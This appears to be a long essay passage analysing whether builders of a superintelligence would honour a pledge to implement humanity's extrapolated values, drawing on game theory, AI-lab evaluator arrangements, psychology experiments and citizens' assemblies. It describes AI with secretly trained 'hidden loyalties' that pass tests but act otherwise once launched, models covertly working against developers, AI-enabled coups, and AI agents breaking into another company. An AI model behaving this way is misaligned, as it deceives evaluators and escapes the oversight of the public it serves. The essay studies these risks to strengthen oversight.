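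Bostrom sees three drawbacks to previewing the result, even if the oracle works. First, a preview could destroy the peace that CEV is meant to keep, because rivals who had each expected to be proved right would learn before the launch which of them had lost. Second, sponsors of an AI that did whatever was morally right might back out when they saw the sacrifices it required. Third, people who could reject any draft that didn't match their current preferences might end up with a future that had no surprises and no room to grow.

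Bostrom still thinks it would be prudent to look at the result. His reviewer could only veto it, not adjust the details, and after a few vetoes the project would end. This is stricter than Yudkowsky's limit, since Yudkowsky suggests it might be better to continue past three tries than to let humanity perish. A reviewer who knows that the next veto will end the project has a reason to be less fussy. That discourages gerrymandering, but it also encourages the reviewer to approve a design that might be broken. This side effect is awkward because Bostrom wants ratification mainly to prevent catastrophic errors, and it would be worst if the first attempts had failed because the team was careless.

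He also describes a way to limit CEV that doesn't depend on the builders' opinions. The AI would take whichever morally permissible action humanity's CEV preferred, and shut itself down if there were no moral truths or if creating it had been wrong. The team could then let the AI decide whether compulsory uploading was permissible. But if the only permissible action were the one that produced the most pleasure, the AI might convert everything it could reach into machinery that generates pleasure, and everyone would probably die. Bostrom would rather keep at least a galaxy for people, and a builder who agrees with him wants to be able to refuse what morality requires as well as what humanity's CEV prefers.

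### Why a judge can't make up for a bad goal

Thomas Cederborg's *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* argues that working out which goal the AI should have is no less urgent if a judge can stop a terrible result. The judge in question is one the AI has extrapolated. Cederborg doesn't object to having such a judge, only to relying on one.

Some of his reasons would apply to any safety device. The switch might fail when somebody needs it. Reckless people who think their goal is obviously right might remove it. Sensible people might disable it too, after it had stopped several launches in a row. They could reasonably suspect that the switch was faulty, and they might decide to take the risk if a rival was about to launch an AI with a terrible goal. A limit on vetoes therefore provides little protection under pressure, since the builders can respond to too many refusals by removing the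 judge.

He also argues that a judge could work exactly as designed and still approve something the original person would hate. Suppose the designers are wrong about what a human mind is, so the extrapolation starts from something closely related to the person's mind but different in an important way. The resulting "Extrapolated Thing" is intelligent enough to realize that it doesn't come from a human. It feels uneasy about blocking a decision that humans made, so it approves any goal they choose. The real person doesn't object either, because he never understood what was wrong with the goal. The AI has no reason to object, because its makers' mistaken definitions determine its goal.

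Cederborg thinks that requiring the extrapolated judge to approve of the way it was extrapolated, though a natural precaution, could make matters worse. The requirement favours minds that approve of any procedure that happens to produce them. It also excludes minds that can see a flaw in the procedure. Humanity's extrapolation may well contain the same flaw, and those minds would be the best able to spot it.

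The details of these cases are far-fetched, and Cederborg doesn't estimate how likely they are. But the cases show that extrapolating a judge doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to define the extrapolation correctly.

His most surprising claim is that a judge could make a terrible outcome more likely by catching faults that would have prevented it. Suppose a team has chosen a goal that would create a world worse than extinction, but each design has a 90% chance of a fault that would kill everyone instead. The judge catches every such fault but sees nothing wrong with the goal.

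| | World worse than extinction | Extinction | No launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge, one launch | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| Judge, up to three tries | 27% | 0% | 73% |
| Judge, up to sixteen tries | 81% | 0% | 19% |

Most people would prefer the second row to the first, unless they thought the bad world was far worse than extinction. The third row is harder to defend because the judge is equally good at catching faults in both, but the extra tries give the team many more chances to hit a target it should not have chosen. Cederborg thinks an extrapolated judge might well benefit an ordinary bystander if the AI's goal gave that person real influence over which wishes about them it adopted. Without that influence, he doubts the judge's protection could outweigh the danger.

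### Is it neutral to refuse?

Yudkowsky's case for an off switch relies on the idea that if the builders say no before the launch, humanity will be "no worse off than before". Bostrom disagrees. He writes that anything the builders do at that point, including abandoning the project, would have world-historical consequences.

Yudkowsky may mean only that the team's AI will have done nothing to anyone. That is true, but the builders have to judge the refusal by what will happen next, not by how it compares with the world before the launch. In the same 2004 paper, he expects careless projects to destroy the Earth sooner or later if nobody stops them. A team that switches off its AI therefore leaves everyone to face the danger the AI was meant to remove.

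Suppose the builders score an abhorrent result at −20, a future without any superintelligence at 0, and a rival's AI at −100. If there is a 10% chance that the rival launches after they refuse, refusing is worth −10 on average, which is better than going ahead. At 40% it is worth −40, so they should run the result they abhor. The two options are equal at 20%. A future without superintelligence isn't really a fixed 0, because other dangers would remain. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence would almost eliminate the danger from asteroids and supervolcanoes and reduce the danger from other new technologies, though building one would carry a substantial existential risk of its own.

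Refusing the result also may not put humanity back where it was, because the project may already have changed the world. Other groups might have stood aside because they trusted this one, or copied its methods.

A builder can still feel more responsible for what their own AI does than for what a rival's does. Someone who won't torture a prisoner may be right to refuse even if a crueller guard will take over. This supports a right to refuse, but refusing may still do harm. Yudkowsky advises programmers never to commit any act without giving "some humane higher intelligence a veto". He doesn't extend this to switching the AI off, presumably because he regards that as declining to act, but the distinction may not matter much to everyone waiting on the team's decision.

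Under Arbital's rule, contributors vote only on whether the result is too horrible in itself, ignoring whether a refusal might get them something better. Taken literally, this rule would have them refuse a horrible result even if a rival were about to launch something worse. Builders who fear a rival will want to let contributors consider the alternatives. But contributors who can do that can also refuse an acceptable result in the hope of a better one, and then they are bargaining over the future again.

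## Would the promise outlast the need for other people's support?

Contributors and the public can bargain with builders only while the builders need something from them. By the time a superintelligence is ready to launch, the funders have paid, the staff have done the work, and rival projects may be too far behind to catch up. Even a builder who overcame the problem in Kavka's toxin puzzle, and sincerely meant the impartiality pledge when making it, could then break it and lose little.

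Economists call this problem time inconsistency. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best one to commit to in advance, but the planner would later do better to drop it, even with the same aims. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that even a well-informed government whose goals everyone shares can face this problem.

In one of their examples, a government doesn't want anyone to build houses on a flood plain, so it wants people to believe it will never pay for dams there. But people can see that the government will protect the houses once they are standing. So they build, and the army's engineers then put up dams and levees. Patents raise a similar problem. The prospect of a temporary monopoly encourages people to invent things, but once an invention exists, the public would gain if the government withdrew the patent and let anybody make it.

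Supporters of an AI project are like inventors who rely on patents, because they contribute first and depend on someone else to keep a promise afterwards. Governments have a reason to keep honouring patents, since they want more inventions and breaking the promise would discourage future inventors. A builder with a working superintelligence may never need other people's support again, and would then lack this reason to keep the promise.

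Kydland and Prescott argue that policymakers can do better under a fixed rule than if they are free to pick the best action each time, even if they consider the whole future. Later policymakers have no reason to care how expectations about them influenced choices that people have already made. A builder might also do better if bound by a fixed rule.

### The pledge before and after success

Suppose a builder scores a future based on their own design at 1, and a failed or stopped project at 0. They think a future based on humanity's extrapolated values has a 90% chance of being nearly as good, at 0.8, and a 10% chance of being abhorrent, at −1. Without the pledge, the project has a 30% chance of success. With it, enough people help or stand aside to raise the chance to 60%.

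Without the pledge, the project is worth 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 to the builder. Humanity's result is worth 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.62 on average, so making and keeping the pledge is worth 0.6 × 0.62 = 0.372. Because this is more than 0.3, even a builder who cares only about their own scores should make the pledge and would be glad to be bound by it.

Once the project succeeds, the extra 30 percentage points no longer give the builder a reason to keep the pledge. The builder can now be certain of getting their own design, and will keep the pledge only if breaking it carries a large enough penalty. A penalty is anything that makes redesign less attractive, such as prison, sabotage by the staff or a guilty conscience.

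| Situation after success | Score for keeping the pledge | Score for redesigning | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good result | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Abhorrent result, no veto allowed | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Abhorrent result, veto allowed | 0 (by stopping the AI) | 1 | 1 |

A penalty of 0.5 would make the builder keep the pledge nine times out of ten. The builder would break it in the remaining case, when other people most need it because the builder's wishes differ from humanity's.

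Allowing a veto halves the penalty needed to hold the builder to the pledge in the abhorrent case. It also makes the pledge more attractive, because the builder never has to run a result they score at −1. If supporters are just as willing to help, the pledge is now worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.432. However, a dangerous rival could make stopping much worse than 0, which would raise the penalty needed.

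Supporters can make the same calculation, and if they see no penalty, they should expect a redesign whatever the result. The pledge should then win no support, leaving the builder back at 0.3, which is 0.072 less than it would get with a believable promise. A builder who deceives everyone gets 0.6, more than an honest one can. Honest builders therefore have a selfish reason to look for a penalty that outsiders can see, and dishonest builders have a reason to fake one.

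If outsiders have only a one-in-four chance of noticing a redesign, the penalty must be four times as large: 0.8 for a good result, 8 for an abhorrent one, and 4 for an abhorrent one with a veto. Guilt doesn't depend on outsiders noticing, but it may not prevent a redesign when the result would be abhorrent, because someone who would feel guilty about breaking a promise might feel guiltier about carrying out something monstrous.

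### Do people count only because they can object?

If a builder pledged impartiality only to win support, their reason for keeping the pledge disappears once they no longer need that support.

Arbital's case for extrapolating all living humans depends heavily on the need for other people's support. The page gives other reasons for leaving out animals, such as the strange things they might want, but concedes that contributors could use those reasons to leave out everyone except themselves.

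On this account, the public differs from the animals in that people are paying for the project, letting it go ahead, or liable to get angry with anyone who takes over the world unfairly. Intelligent aliens, if there are any, "aren't here to protest", and the physicist Leo Szilard is dead and can't complain that he was left out. Once the builders have succeeded, living people could still protest, but their protests might have no effect.

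Bargaining is only part of Arbital's case for including people. Arbital also includes young children and tribes that have never heard of AI, who can't support or oppose the project. One reason is that ignoring powerless living people seems much worse than ignoring powerless dead ones. Another is that these people will be present in the future the AI creates. Both reasons would still apply after the launch.

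The commenter who pointed out that equal weights would strip researchers, investors and regulators of influence also described a peace settlement that would give each person enough influence to remove any incentive to defect. That would give a lot of influence to an investor who could fund a rival project and almost none to a subsistence farmer. The commenter also imagined becoming dictator of the world and wanting to behave decently. Some people would object if the dictator shared all resources equally, and others would object to leaving them where they were. Bargaining alone would not produce equal weights, so equal weighting needs a defence based on fairness.

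Some critics of CEV think builders would include other people only as far as politics forced them to. They argue that a result based on the builders' own volitions is by definition best for them. When someone doubted that such an arbitrary group could attract enough support, one critic answered that it would need only stealth.

That view fits the builder in the example, who scores their own design at 1 however they impose it. A builder who values fairness for its own sake would score an imposed future lower, perhaps at 0.7, and so would prefer humanity's good result, at 0.8, without any penalty. In the abhorrent case they would still need a penalty of 1.7, or 0.7 if they could veto the result. Valuing fairness can therefore give builders much of the reason to keep the promise that bargaining gave them, but it doesn't remove the temptation to break it in the worst case.

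### Fair shares and cheap generosity

*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) offers an argument from fairness that doesn't require anyone to have bargaining power. Its example is a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. If somebody builds a superintelligence, she bears part of the risk without having agreed to it, so she should get a fair part of the benefits if things go well. Her claim is just as strong after the launch, but it is a claim to compensation, which a builder could meet by making her rich and healthy without giving her any say over what the AI does.

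They also argue that sharing is prudent while nobody knows who will build the first superintelligence. They think most people would rather be sure of power over their own life than have a 10% chance of power over ten lives. So ten rivals with equal chances of winning might all agree in advance to share control. But they would agree because each of them could lose, and the winner no longer faces that risk. A builder who made the pledge for this reason might therefore break it after winning.

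Compromise could help by making the promise inexpensive to keep. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5% of it could pay everyone alive $40,000 a year. In a world that rich, they argue, whether the powerful give anything at all matters more than whether they are very generous. A state that could give everyone on Earth an excellent life for 0.1% of its income would do enormous good by giving that much instead of nothing.

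In the example, the builder might now score humanity's good result at 0.99, because giving everyone else what they want takes little away from the builder's own plans. The penalty needed in the good case would fall from 0.2 to 0.01, so even a slight preference for keeping promises would be enough.

This works for wishes that plentiful resources can satisfy and that few people oppose for other reasons. A bigger economy doesn't settle whether an AI may upload people who object. The commenter on Arbital similarly argued that people who just want happy, normal lives might have little left to fight over as resources grow, but that many people also care about what happens in the rest of the world, and those preferences almost inevitably conflict. So plentiful resources can make a builder generous towards people who want different things for themselves without making the builder accept an abhorrent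 result for everybody.

### Not looking, and answering in one bit

These reasons may not be enough, so builders and their supporters could try to make the promise binding before the project succeeds. Arbital suggests that people could agree now on what later builders should do with an AI, and try to create commitment mechanisms or checks and balances to hold them to it.

One such device is a rule against peeking at the result before the AI acts on it. A builder who hasn't seen the result has to compare the value of their own design, 1, with the average value of the possible results, 0.62, so they can't drop the pledge just in the cases where it is hard to keep. They need a penalty of 0.38 to keep it, whereas a builder who had seen an abhorrent result would need a penalty of 2. If the result is good, the penalty needed is slightly larger than if they had looked.

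But builders always have a reason to look at the result. Even an honest builder who would only ever use a veto could raise the average value of a completed project from 0.62 to 0.72 by looking. Outsiders can't easily confirm that nobody looked, since the team could run a copy of the extrapolation somewhere else. Looking may also be the only way to catch a faulty machine before it kills everyone. The rule against looking also doesn't stop builders who never intended to run humanity's result, because they don't need to see it.

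A one-bit channel, such as the Last Judge's yes or no, keeps some of the safety check without giving the builders details they could design around.

The judge might tell the builders more than the one-bit verdict, perhaps under pressure. More importantly, the channel limits what builders know but leaves them in control of the machine. A team could respond to a refusal by deleting the whole mechanism and loading its own design. The channel protects the future from builders who would be tempted by what they saw, but much less from builders who planned a takeover from the beginning.

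### Sharing control with rivals

Builders could give up some of that control by requiring several groups to approve any launch or change to the goal. Suppose one group hates humanity's result and scores it at −1, while another likes it and scores it at 0.8. The first group can't redesign the AI without offering the second something it scores above 0.8. Neither group needs to be especially honest, because each has a reason to stop the other from cheating.

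Divided control works best if the groups holding the keys have opposed convictions. If al-Qaeda's programmers and Yudkowsky each held a key, a future full of atheists would horrify only al-Qaeda's programmers. But if every key-holder abhors the result, they will prefer almost any way of dividing the future among themselves. AI companies that compete for customers could still be poor checks on each other if their leaders had similar views about religion or liberty. Divided control also protects only the key-holders, who might agree to share the future and leave everyone else out.

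Opposed groups can also cause trouble, since they may never agree to launch or may launch too soon. Suppose a launch requires the approval of all five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and their governments want another year to check the goal. If a movement with very different values is about to take power in one of the five, the present governments might launch now for fear of never getting another chance.

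A share of control is also worth little if another group can seize the machines. People who take over a country normally need soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey. In an AI-enabled coup, AI systems would do much of their work. Bostrom and colleagues warn that automated security and surveillance could let a regime survive without support from the public or even most of the elite. A builder who succeeded would be in a similar position.

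AI companies could be in a similar position. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes an essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, which lists AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments. He points out that they control large data centres, know best how to use the most advanced models, and in some cases reach hundreds of millions of users. He has a commercial interest in looking responsible, but calling his own industry a danger is not an obvious way to sell its products.

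### Publishing the goal and letting outsiders check it

A builder could publish the AI's goal and invite outsiders to confirm that the AI has it. This would make it risky to secretly redesign the AI and would give supporters time to act before the launch. It would also help distinguish honest builders from dishonest ones, whose public promises may be identical.

Publishing the goal isn't enough, because the AI might have a hidden loyalty, a secretly trained tendency to serve a particular person or group while appearing to serve everyone. If the published document promises to weight every living human equally, the AI could follow it in every test and then, once launched, resolve each unclear question in favour of the company's founder. A single engineer might plant the loyalty without the rest of the team knowing.

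Inspectors could look for signs of this loyalty in the training data, the records of who changed what, and the AI's behaviour. Behaviour is weak evidence if the loyalty appears only when the stakes are real. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen, of the nonprofit Redwood Research, on how hard it is to make test results informative about other settings. Even if inspectors confirmed that the machine runs the published code, they wouldn't know whether the builders had chosen that code in good faith.

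AI companies haven't promised to carry out CEV, but two have promised a kind of outside inspection. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to "embedded evaluators", independent experts who would work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this. Later that month both companies signed a White House accord that included working with an independent auditor or evaluator, though according to NPR the accord is voluntary and a sign that no regulation is coming for now.

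The companies and the evaluators still had to settle who would control what was published. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing two unnamed people, that both companies were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had reportedly progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that returning evaluators control their methods, conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information without seeking approval over the full text, and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

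Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the six METR employees have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

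An earlier METR review, separate from the new programme, shows why redactions are a problem. In November METR reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year before. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote in response that the company had "redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would expose commercial secrets and show rivals how to go faster.

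That worry seems reasonable, and a CEV project would share it, because the code that makes an extrapolation work might help a careless rival. But someone might have hidden a loyalty in that same code. If the project kept the code secret, the public would have to trust the inspectors' conclusion without seeing the evidence, so the inspectors' independence would matter a great deal.

OpenAI reached agreements with four organisations in November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the agreements give them access to unreleased models, source code and training data, depending on what each assessment needs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged. He notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House accord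 and didn't mention the stronger September promise. He allows that it may be a step towards a fuller arrangement.

One of the four, Apollo Research, will examine whether OpenAI's models could "covertly work against their developers' intentions". That danger is important, but a broken impartiality pledge would create a different one, because a model with a hidden loyalty to the company's leaders might be doing exactly what its developers intended. To catch that, inspectors would have to treat the developers as suspects while depending on them for access and sometimes for money.

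Koivula and Tlaie (2025) warn about this kind of dependence in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. They give the example of Arthur Andersen, an auditor that earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron and ignored signs of fraud there. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. METR seems better placed than Accenture to deliver bad news, though it also needs Anthropic's permission to work inside the company.

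Inspectors also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Without such an employee, a redesign known only to a few engineers would be very hard to find. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

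The record after two months is mixed. Outsiders now have more access, Anthropic appears to have made concessions on publication, and OpenAI has delivered less than its chief executive offered. Both companies still needed investors, customers and the goodwill of governments during that time. A CEV pledge would face a much harder test after success, when even if an inspector found a hidden loyalty, there might be nobody left who could stop the launch.

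### Putting the promise into law

A law could give inspectors the access they now have to negotiate for and punish builders who changed the goal. It would also bind rivals, so a builder who kept the pledge wouldn't lose ground to one who never made it. Anthropic has asked for binding audits of the most advanced models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

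A fine or a prison sentence can deter a company that needs courts, banks and customers. It may not deter a company with a superintelligence, which might no longer need them. The legal process may also be far too slow, because a launch that nobody can reverse might take only a moment. Even a quick lawsuit can take months to file. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over incidents that included a break-in by its AI agents at another company, Hugging Face, that July.

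Legislators also face time inconsistency. A parliament can promise never to let builders replace humanity's wishes with their own, and a later parliament can repeal the promise once the country's own project is ahead. Kydland and Prescott suggest making policy rules slow and difficult to change except in emergencies, for example by having new rules take effect after two years. That delay would give the public time to object, but a government close to having its own superintelligence could declare an emergency. International agreements may be even more fragile, since Bostrom and colleagues expect rapid change to weaken existing ones. They would like governments to be able to change even constitutions quickly during the transition to superintelligence, which would help governments respond to surprises but also make promises easier to cancel.

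If the builder is a government, the people who enforce the law may also want to break it. Law therefore seems most useful early, while builders still depend on others for chips, electricity and staff. It could require builders to divide control of the machines before training begins, and to let inspectors halt a launch as well as report on it.

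## How have people treated fair procedures whose answers they disliked?

Laws that bind AI builders would matter less if people usually accepted the result of a fair procedure even when they disliked it. Nobody has run a CEV, so the nearest evidence comes from smaller promises to follow a procedure. Psychologists have watched people toss a coin to divide up tasks, and governments have asked groups of citizens for recommendations and then decided what to do with them.

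### Overruling a coin

In three studies, the psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues asked 80 female undergraduates to assign one of two tasks to themselves and the other to a second participant, who didn't actually exist (*In a Very Different Voice*, 1997). One task had pleasant consequences and the other was dull. In the first study, nobody mentioned morality, and 16 out of 20 women gave themselves the better task.

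In another study, participants could flip a coin to decide who got the good task, and 10 of the 20 did so. Nine of the ten who flipped gave themselves the good task, as did nine of the ten who didn't. With a fair coin, nine or more of ten flippers would win the toss only about 1% of the time. If five of the flippers lost, as one would expect, about four of them ignored the result.

The people who flipped must have cared about fairness to some extent, since they could have skipped the coin. Batson (2008), in *Moral masquerades*, calls their motive moral hypocrisy, the wish to appear moral while avoiding, if possible, the sacrifices of being moral. He says he found plenty of moral hypocrisy in his experiments and little evidence of moral integrity.

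Perhaps some participants were fooling themselves about the toss, for instance by deciding afterwards what heads had meant. For *Moral Hypocrisy* (1999), Batson's group labelled the coin clearly to prevent this, and the outcome was still unfair. But when participants flipped the coin in front of a mirror, 50% got the good task, as expected with a fair coin.

But the mirror helped only when something had drawn people's attention to moral standards before they acted. Without that, self-awareness led them to adjust their standards to fit their behaviour, and they behaved less morally. If builders are at all similar, a team that examines its motives only after seeing an abhorrent result may talk itself into a redesign. It would do better to write down beforehand what would count as cheating.

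Batson, Thompson and Chen, in *Moral hypocrisy* (2002), tested some other explanations for the coin results and found no support for them. People who took the good task after flipping had rated their conduct as more moral, and one explanation was that this came entirely from those who had honestly won the toss. Apparently, some people who ignored the result still gave themselves credit for flipping the coin.

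These experiments are small, and the most striking figure comes from just ten people. A later paper, *Moral hypocrisy: impression management or self-deception?*, reports three studies with 256 participants in total. Again, people would let an apparently fair coin decide how much money they got only if they could fudge the result. The paper takes this as a sign that hypocrites know what they are doing, while Batson thinks that full-blown moral hypocrisy requires self-deception. This disagreement matters to anyone inspecting an AI project, because a builder who is consciously keeping a way out may leave plans that an inspector can find, while a self-deceived builder would sincerely deny having any.

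Batson also reports that imagining yourself in the other person's place, as the Golden Rule recommends, has only a limited effect on how people behave. This is a problem for Yudkowsky's al-Qaeda argument, because the exercise may show builders what they should do without getting them to do it.

People also predict their own conduct badly. In an experiment reported in *What we say and what we do*, participants had £20 and could keep more of it by letting another person come to harm. Of those who only imagined the choice, 7% said they would let the other person be harmed to keep any of the money. When the money and the harm were real, every participant kept some, with an average of £12.52, compared with £1.53 in the imaginary version. A separate group asked to forecast the results expected participants to be kinder when the choice was real.

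This should make outsiders wary when a builder sincerely predicts that they would honour a result they disliked. But everyone in these experiments was tempted by money or a nicer task, and most people would be ashamed of cheating for a nicer task. Builders who stopped an AI from forcibly uploading people might be proud of it. A mirror wouldn't restrain them, because by their own moral standards they should interfere.

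### France's promise of "no filter"

France's Citizens' Convention for the Climate comes closer to an AI builder's promise, because a powerful person committed himself before he knew the answer. A lottery picked 150 people, who worked together for more than eight months. According to CESE, the state advisory council that organised the Convention, they had to find a way to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice".

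In January 2020, while the members of the Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat were still at work, President Emmanuel Macron announced that their proposals would go "without a filter" to a referendum, to a vote in parliament or straight into regulations. This account comes from *Propositions de la Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat* (2020) by Réseau Action Climat, a network of environmental groups that wanted the government to adopt the proposals. The members adopted their final report that June with 95% of the votes cast (Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat, 2020).

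The report contained 149 proposals. Eight days later, Macron used what he called "jokers" to reject three of them. Xony's *Emmanuel Macron on Convention Citoyenne*, an unsigned summary, lists the three as a constitutional amendment placing the environment above other values, a 4% tax on dividends, and a speed limit of 110 km/h.

Accounts differ about what Macron promised for the other 146 proposals. The news site Natura Sciences reports that he committed to pass them on unfiltered. But an opposition member of parliament that week described him only as ready to open an unfiltered "discussion" of them, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de la convention citoyenne pour le climat*. The campaign group Attac made a similar complaint in *Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat* (2020), arguing that the government stayed vague throughout about how it would treat the proposals and that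 Macron openly meant to be the last filter.

Macron's three refusals resemble the veto that Yudkowsky allows builders. Macron announced them and didn't pretend that the Convention had proposed something else. Counting only those refusals would suggest that he honoured 98% of the result.

But the government also rewrote proposals that he had let through. For example, the Convention wanted to make ecocide, meaning severe destruction of the environment, a crime. The government's version made it a *délit*, a less serious class of offence. Members later gave the government low marks for this and other measures. A source at the environment ministry told Natura Sciences that the criticism was no surprise, and that the government had been open about disagreeing on some measures, including ecocide.

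The Convention had tried to prevent such rewriting by having legal experts help its members draft proposals that could go directly to parliament. *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* (OECD, 2020) explains that this leaves officials less room for "translation". It didn't help much, because the government still controlled the text of the bill. In May 2021 a member of parliament submitted a written question, on behalf of a citizen, about the promise to pass on the proposals unfiltered. She renewed it the following January, and it lapsed when the parliamentary term ended in June 2022 (Assemblée nationale, *Reprise « sans filtre » des propositions de la CCC*, 2021).

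AI builders have similar opportunities. A team that would never openly refuse to carry out humanity's extrapolated values could still weaken them while turning them into something the AI can act on.

### Iceland's unadopted constitution

The French government could say that it simply disagreed, while many opponents of Iceland's draft constitution said that the procedure had produced a bad document.

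Icelanders elected an assembly to draft a new constitution, but the Supreme Court annulled the election in January 2011 because of flaws in how it was run. Parliament then appointed most of the winners to a Constitutional Council with much the same job, and put the council's draft to a referendum in October 2012. According to nordics.info's *Iceland’s Constitutional Revision and the “New Constitution”*, the referendum asked voters whether the draft should form the basis of a new constitution, not whether to approve or reject it outright. Sixty-seven percent said yes.

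The promise was weaker than that figure suggests. The referendum was only advisory, according to the law blog I-CONnect, because two successive parliaments have to approve a constitutional amendment in Iceland. The bill stalled in parliament in the spring of 2013, and no later parliament has adopted it.

Critics had respectable reasons for opposing it. The law scholar Björg Thorarensen reports that many Icelandic academics found the proposed system complex and inconsistent, as did the Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutions. She also says the exercise raised the question of whether a democracy may hand its elected representatives' task to another body. According to nordics.info, some worried that the Council had borrowed from so many foreign constitutions that the parts didn't fit together.

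The draft's supporters suspected other motives. The draft would have made natural resources public property, which could be licensed for short terms but not sold. This threatened the owners of fishing vessels, who had valuable rights to the catch. A supporter writing on Verfassungsblog (2013) says many vessel owners disliked the prospect of losing these rights, and infers that they must have given generously to politicians. He offers no direct evidence that they did. He also thinks the bill would never have passed in a secret ballot, even after the referendum.

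Both explanations could be true. A constitution written by a committee will contain real flaws, and people who expect to lose by it have good reason to look for them. Anyone watching a team reject humanity's extrapolated volition would face the same difficulty. The team may be right that the machine is faulty, even if it wouldn't have searched as hard for a fault had it liked the result.

Some defenders of the Icelandic draft argue that its quality stopped mattering once voters had approved it. That seems too strong, since voters who accept a text as a basis for a constitution presumably expect someone to correct its mistakes. But Parliament could have corrected them and passed the rest. It passed nothing, so concern about the drafting is less convincing as a full explanation of its inaction.

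### Ireland hands the veto to the voters

Ireland's Citizens' Assembly had 99 members, chosen at random. Parliament set its agenda, which began with the Eighth Amendment, a constitutional provision that gave a pregnant woman and the unborn an equal right to life and banned abortion in nearly all cases. (The other topics ranged from an ageing population to fixed-term parliaments, according to the Citizens' Assembly's *Final Report on Manner in which Referenda are Held Fixed Term Parliaments* (2023).)

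Parliament promised only to consider the Assembly's recommendations. In 2017, 87% of the Assembly's members voted against keeping the provision in full, according to JURIST's *Ireland parliament committee to recommend limited legalization of abortion* (2017). A committee from both houses then examined the recommendations. From September to December it questioned doctors, lawyers and people with personal experience of the subject, according to the Irish news site The Journal.

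The committee backed repeal by 14 votes to 6, with its chairwoman abstaining. It also supported abortion up to 12 weeks, partly because a law limited to cases of rape and incest would be hard to write. According to The Irish Times' *How the Eighth Amendment committee voted*, it rejected only two of the Assembly's recommendations, which would have allowed abortion for socio-economic reasons and for non-fatal foetal abnormalities.

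Another difference, not included in that count, is that the Assembly had rejected simple repeal and wanted a new, more liberal article instead, according to SpunOut's *Major reforms proposed to Ireland’s abortion laws*. The final wording replaced the ban with a power for parliament to legislate, which was close to the Assembly's request, and voters approved it in May 2018.

Ireland's politicians followed their assembly much further than Iceland's followed theirs, probably in part because they didn't make the final decision. Ireland can't change its constitution without a referendum, so a politician who doubted that 99 people could speak for the country could leave the decision to the voters. The two largest parties also gave their members a free vote, so none of them had to defend a party line against their own conscience.

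Most voters had also heard of the Assembly that made the proposal. The OECD reports that 66% of the 3,779 voters in an exit poll knew of it. Politicians who dropped its main recommendation would have had to explain why to those voters.

Abortion is one of the few subjects in this evidence on which people's convictions were as strong as builders' might be about compulsory uploading. Two members of the Irish committee said they weren't in favour of abortion, but argued that women were already using abortion pills and that the law needed to regulate this. They had a practical reason to give way, which is different from respecting a procedure. The six members who opposed repeal voted no rather than defer, and lost. We can therefore learn little from Ireland about what they would have done if any one of them could have stopped the referendum alone.

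### How often do governments say yes?

Famous cases may be unusual, so it helps to look at larger counts. OECD's *Citizen participation and deliberation* counts 716 citizens' assemblies, juries and similar exercises across 28 member countries between 1979 and 2023. (AI companies have run public consultations too.)

The OECD's 2020 study had data on what happened to the recommendations in 55 of its 289 cases. Public authorities carried out all the recommendations in 36% of those 55 cases, more than half in another 40%, and none in six cases (11%). These figures may overstate how often authorities followed recommendations, because governments that ignored their citizens may have been less likely to keep records of it. The study also uses both "accepted" and "implemented" to describe what authorities did with recommendations, and these can be very different things.

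Most of these exercises dealt with modest questions. About half were local and only 15% were national, according to Česnulaitytė in *Key trends*, a chapter of the same study. The most common subject was urban planning, and a mayor doesn't have to overcome strong moral objections to accept a jury's advice on where to put a road. Climate and nature are more contentious. More than 200 assemblies and juries have discussed them in the past five years, but their recommendations too often "fail to land", writes Graham Smith, a political scientist who studies such bodies, in *Ensuring citizens' assemblies land*.

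The OECD's average doesn't separate recommendations that governments wanted anyway from ones they disliked, and the OECD calls for more research on cherry-picking. Governments with the same average may treat unwelcome recommendations very differently, like the two imaginary builders who were equally likely to run humanity's result. Telling such governments apart requires following individual proposals.

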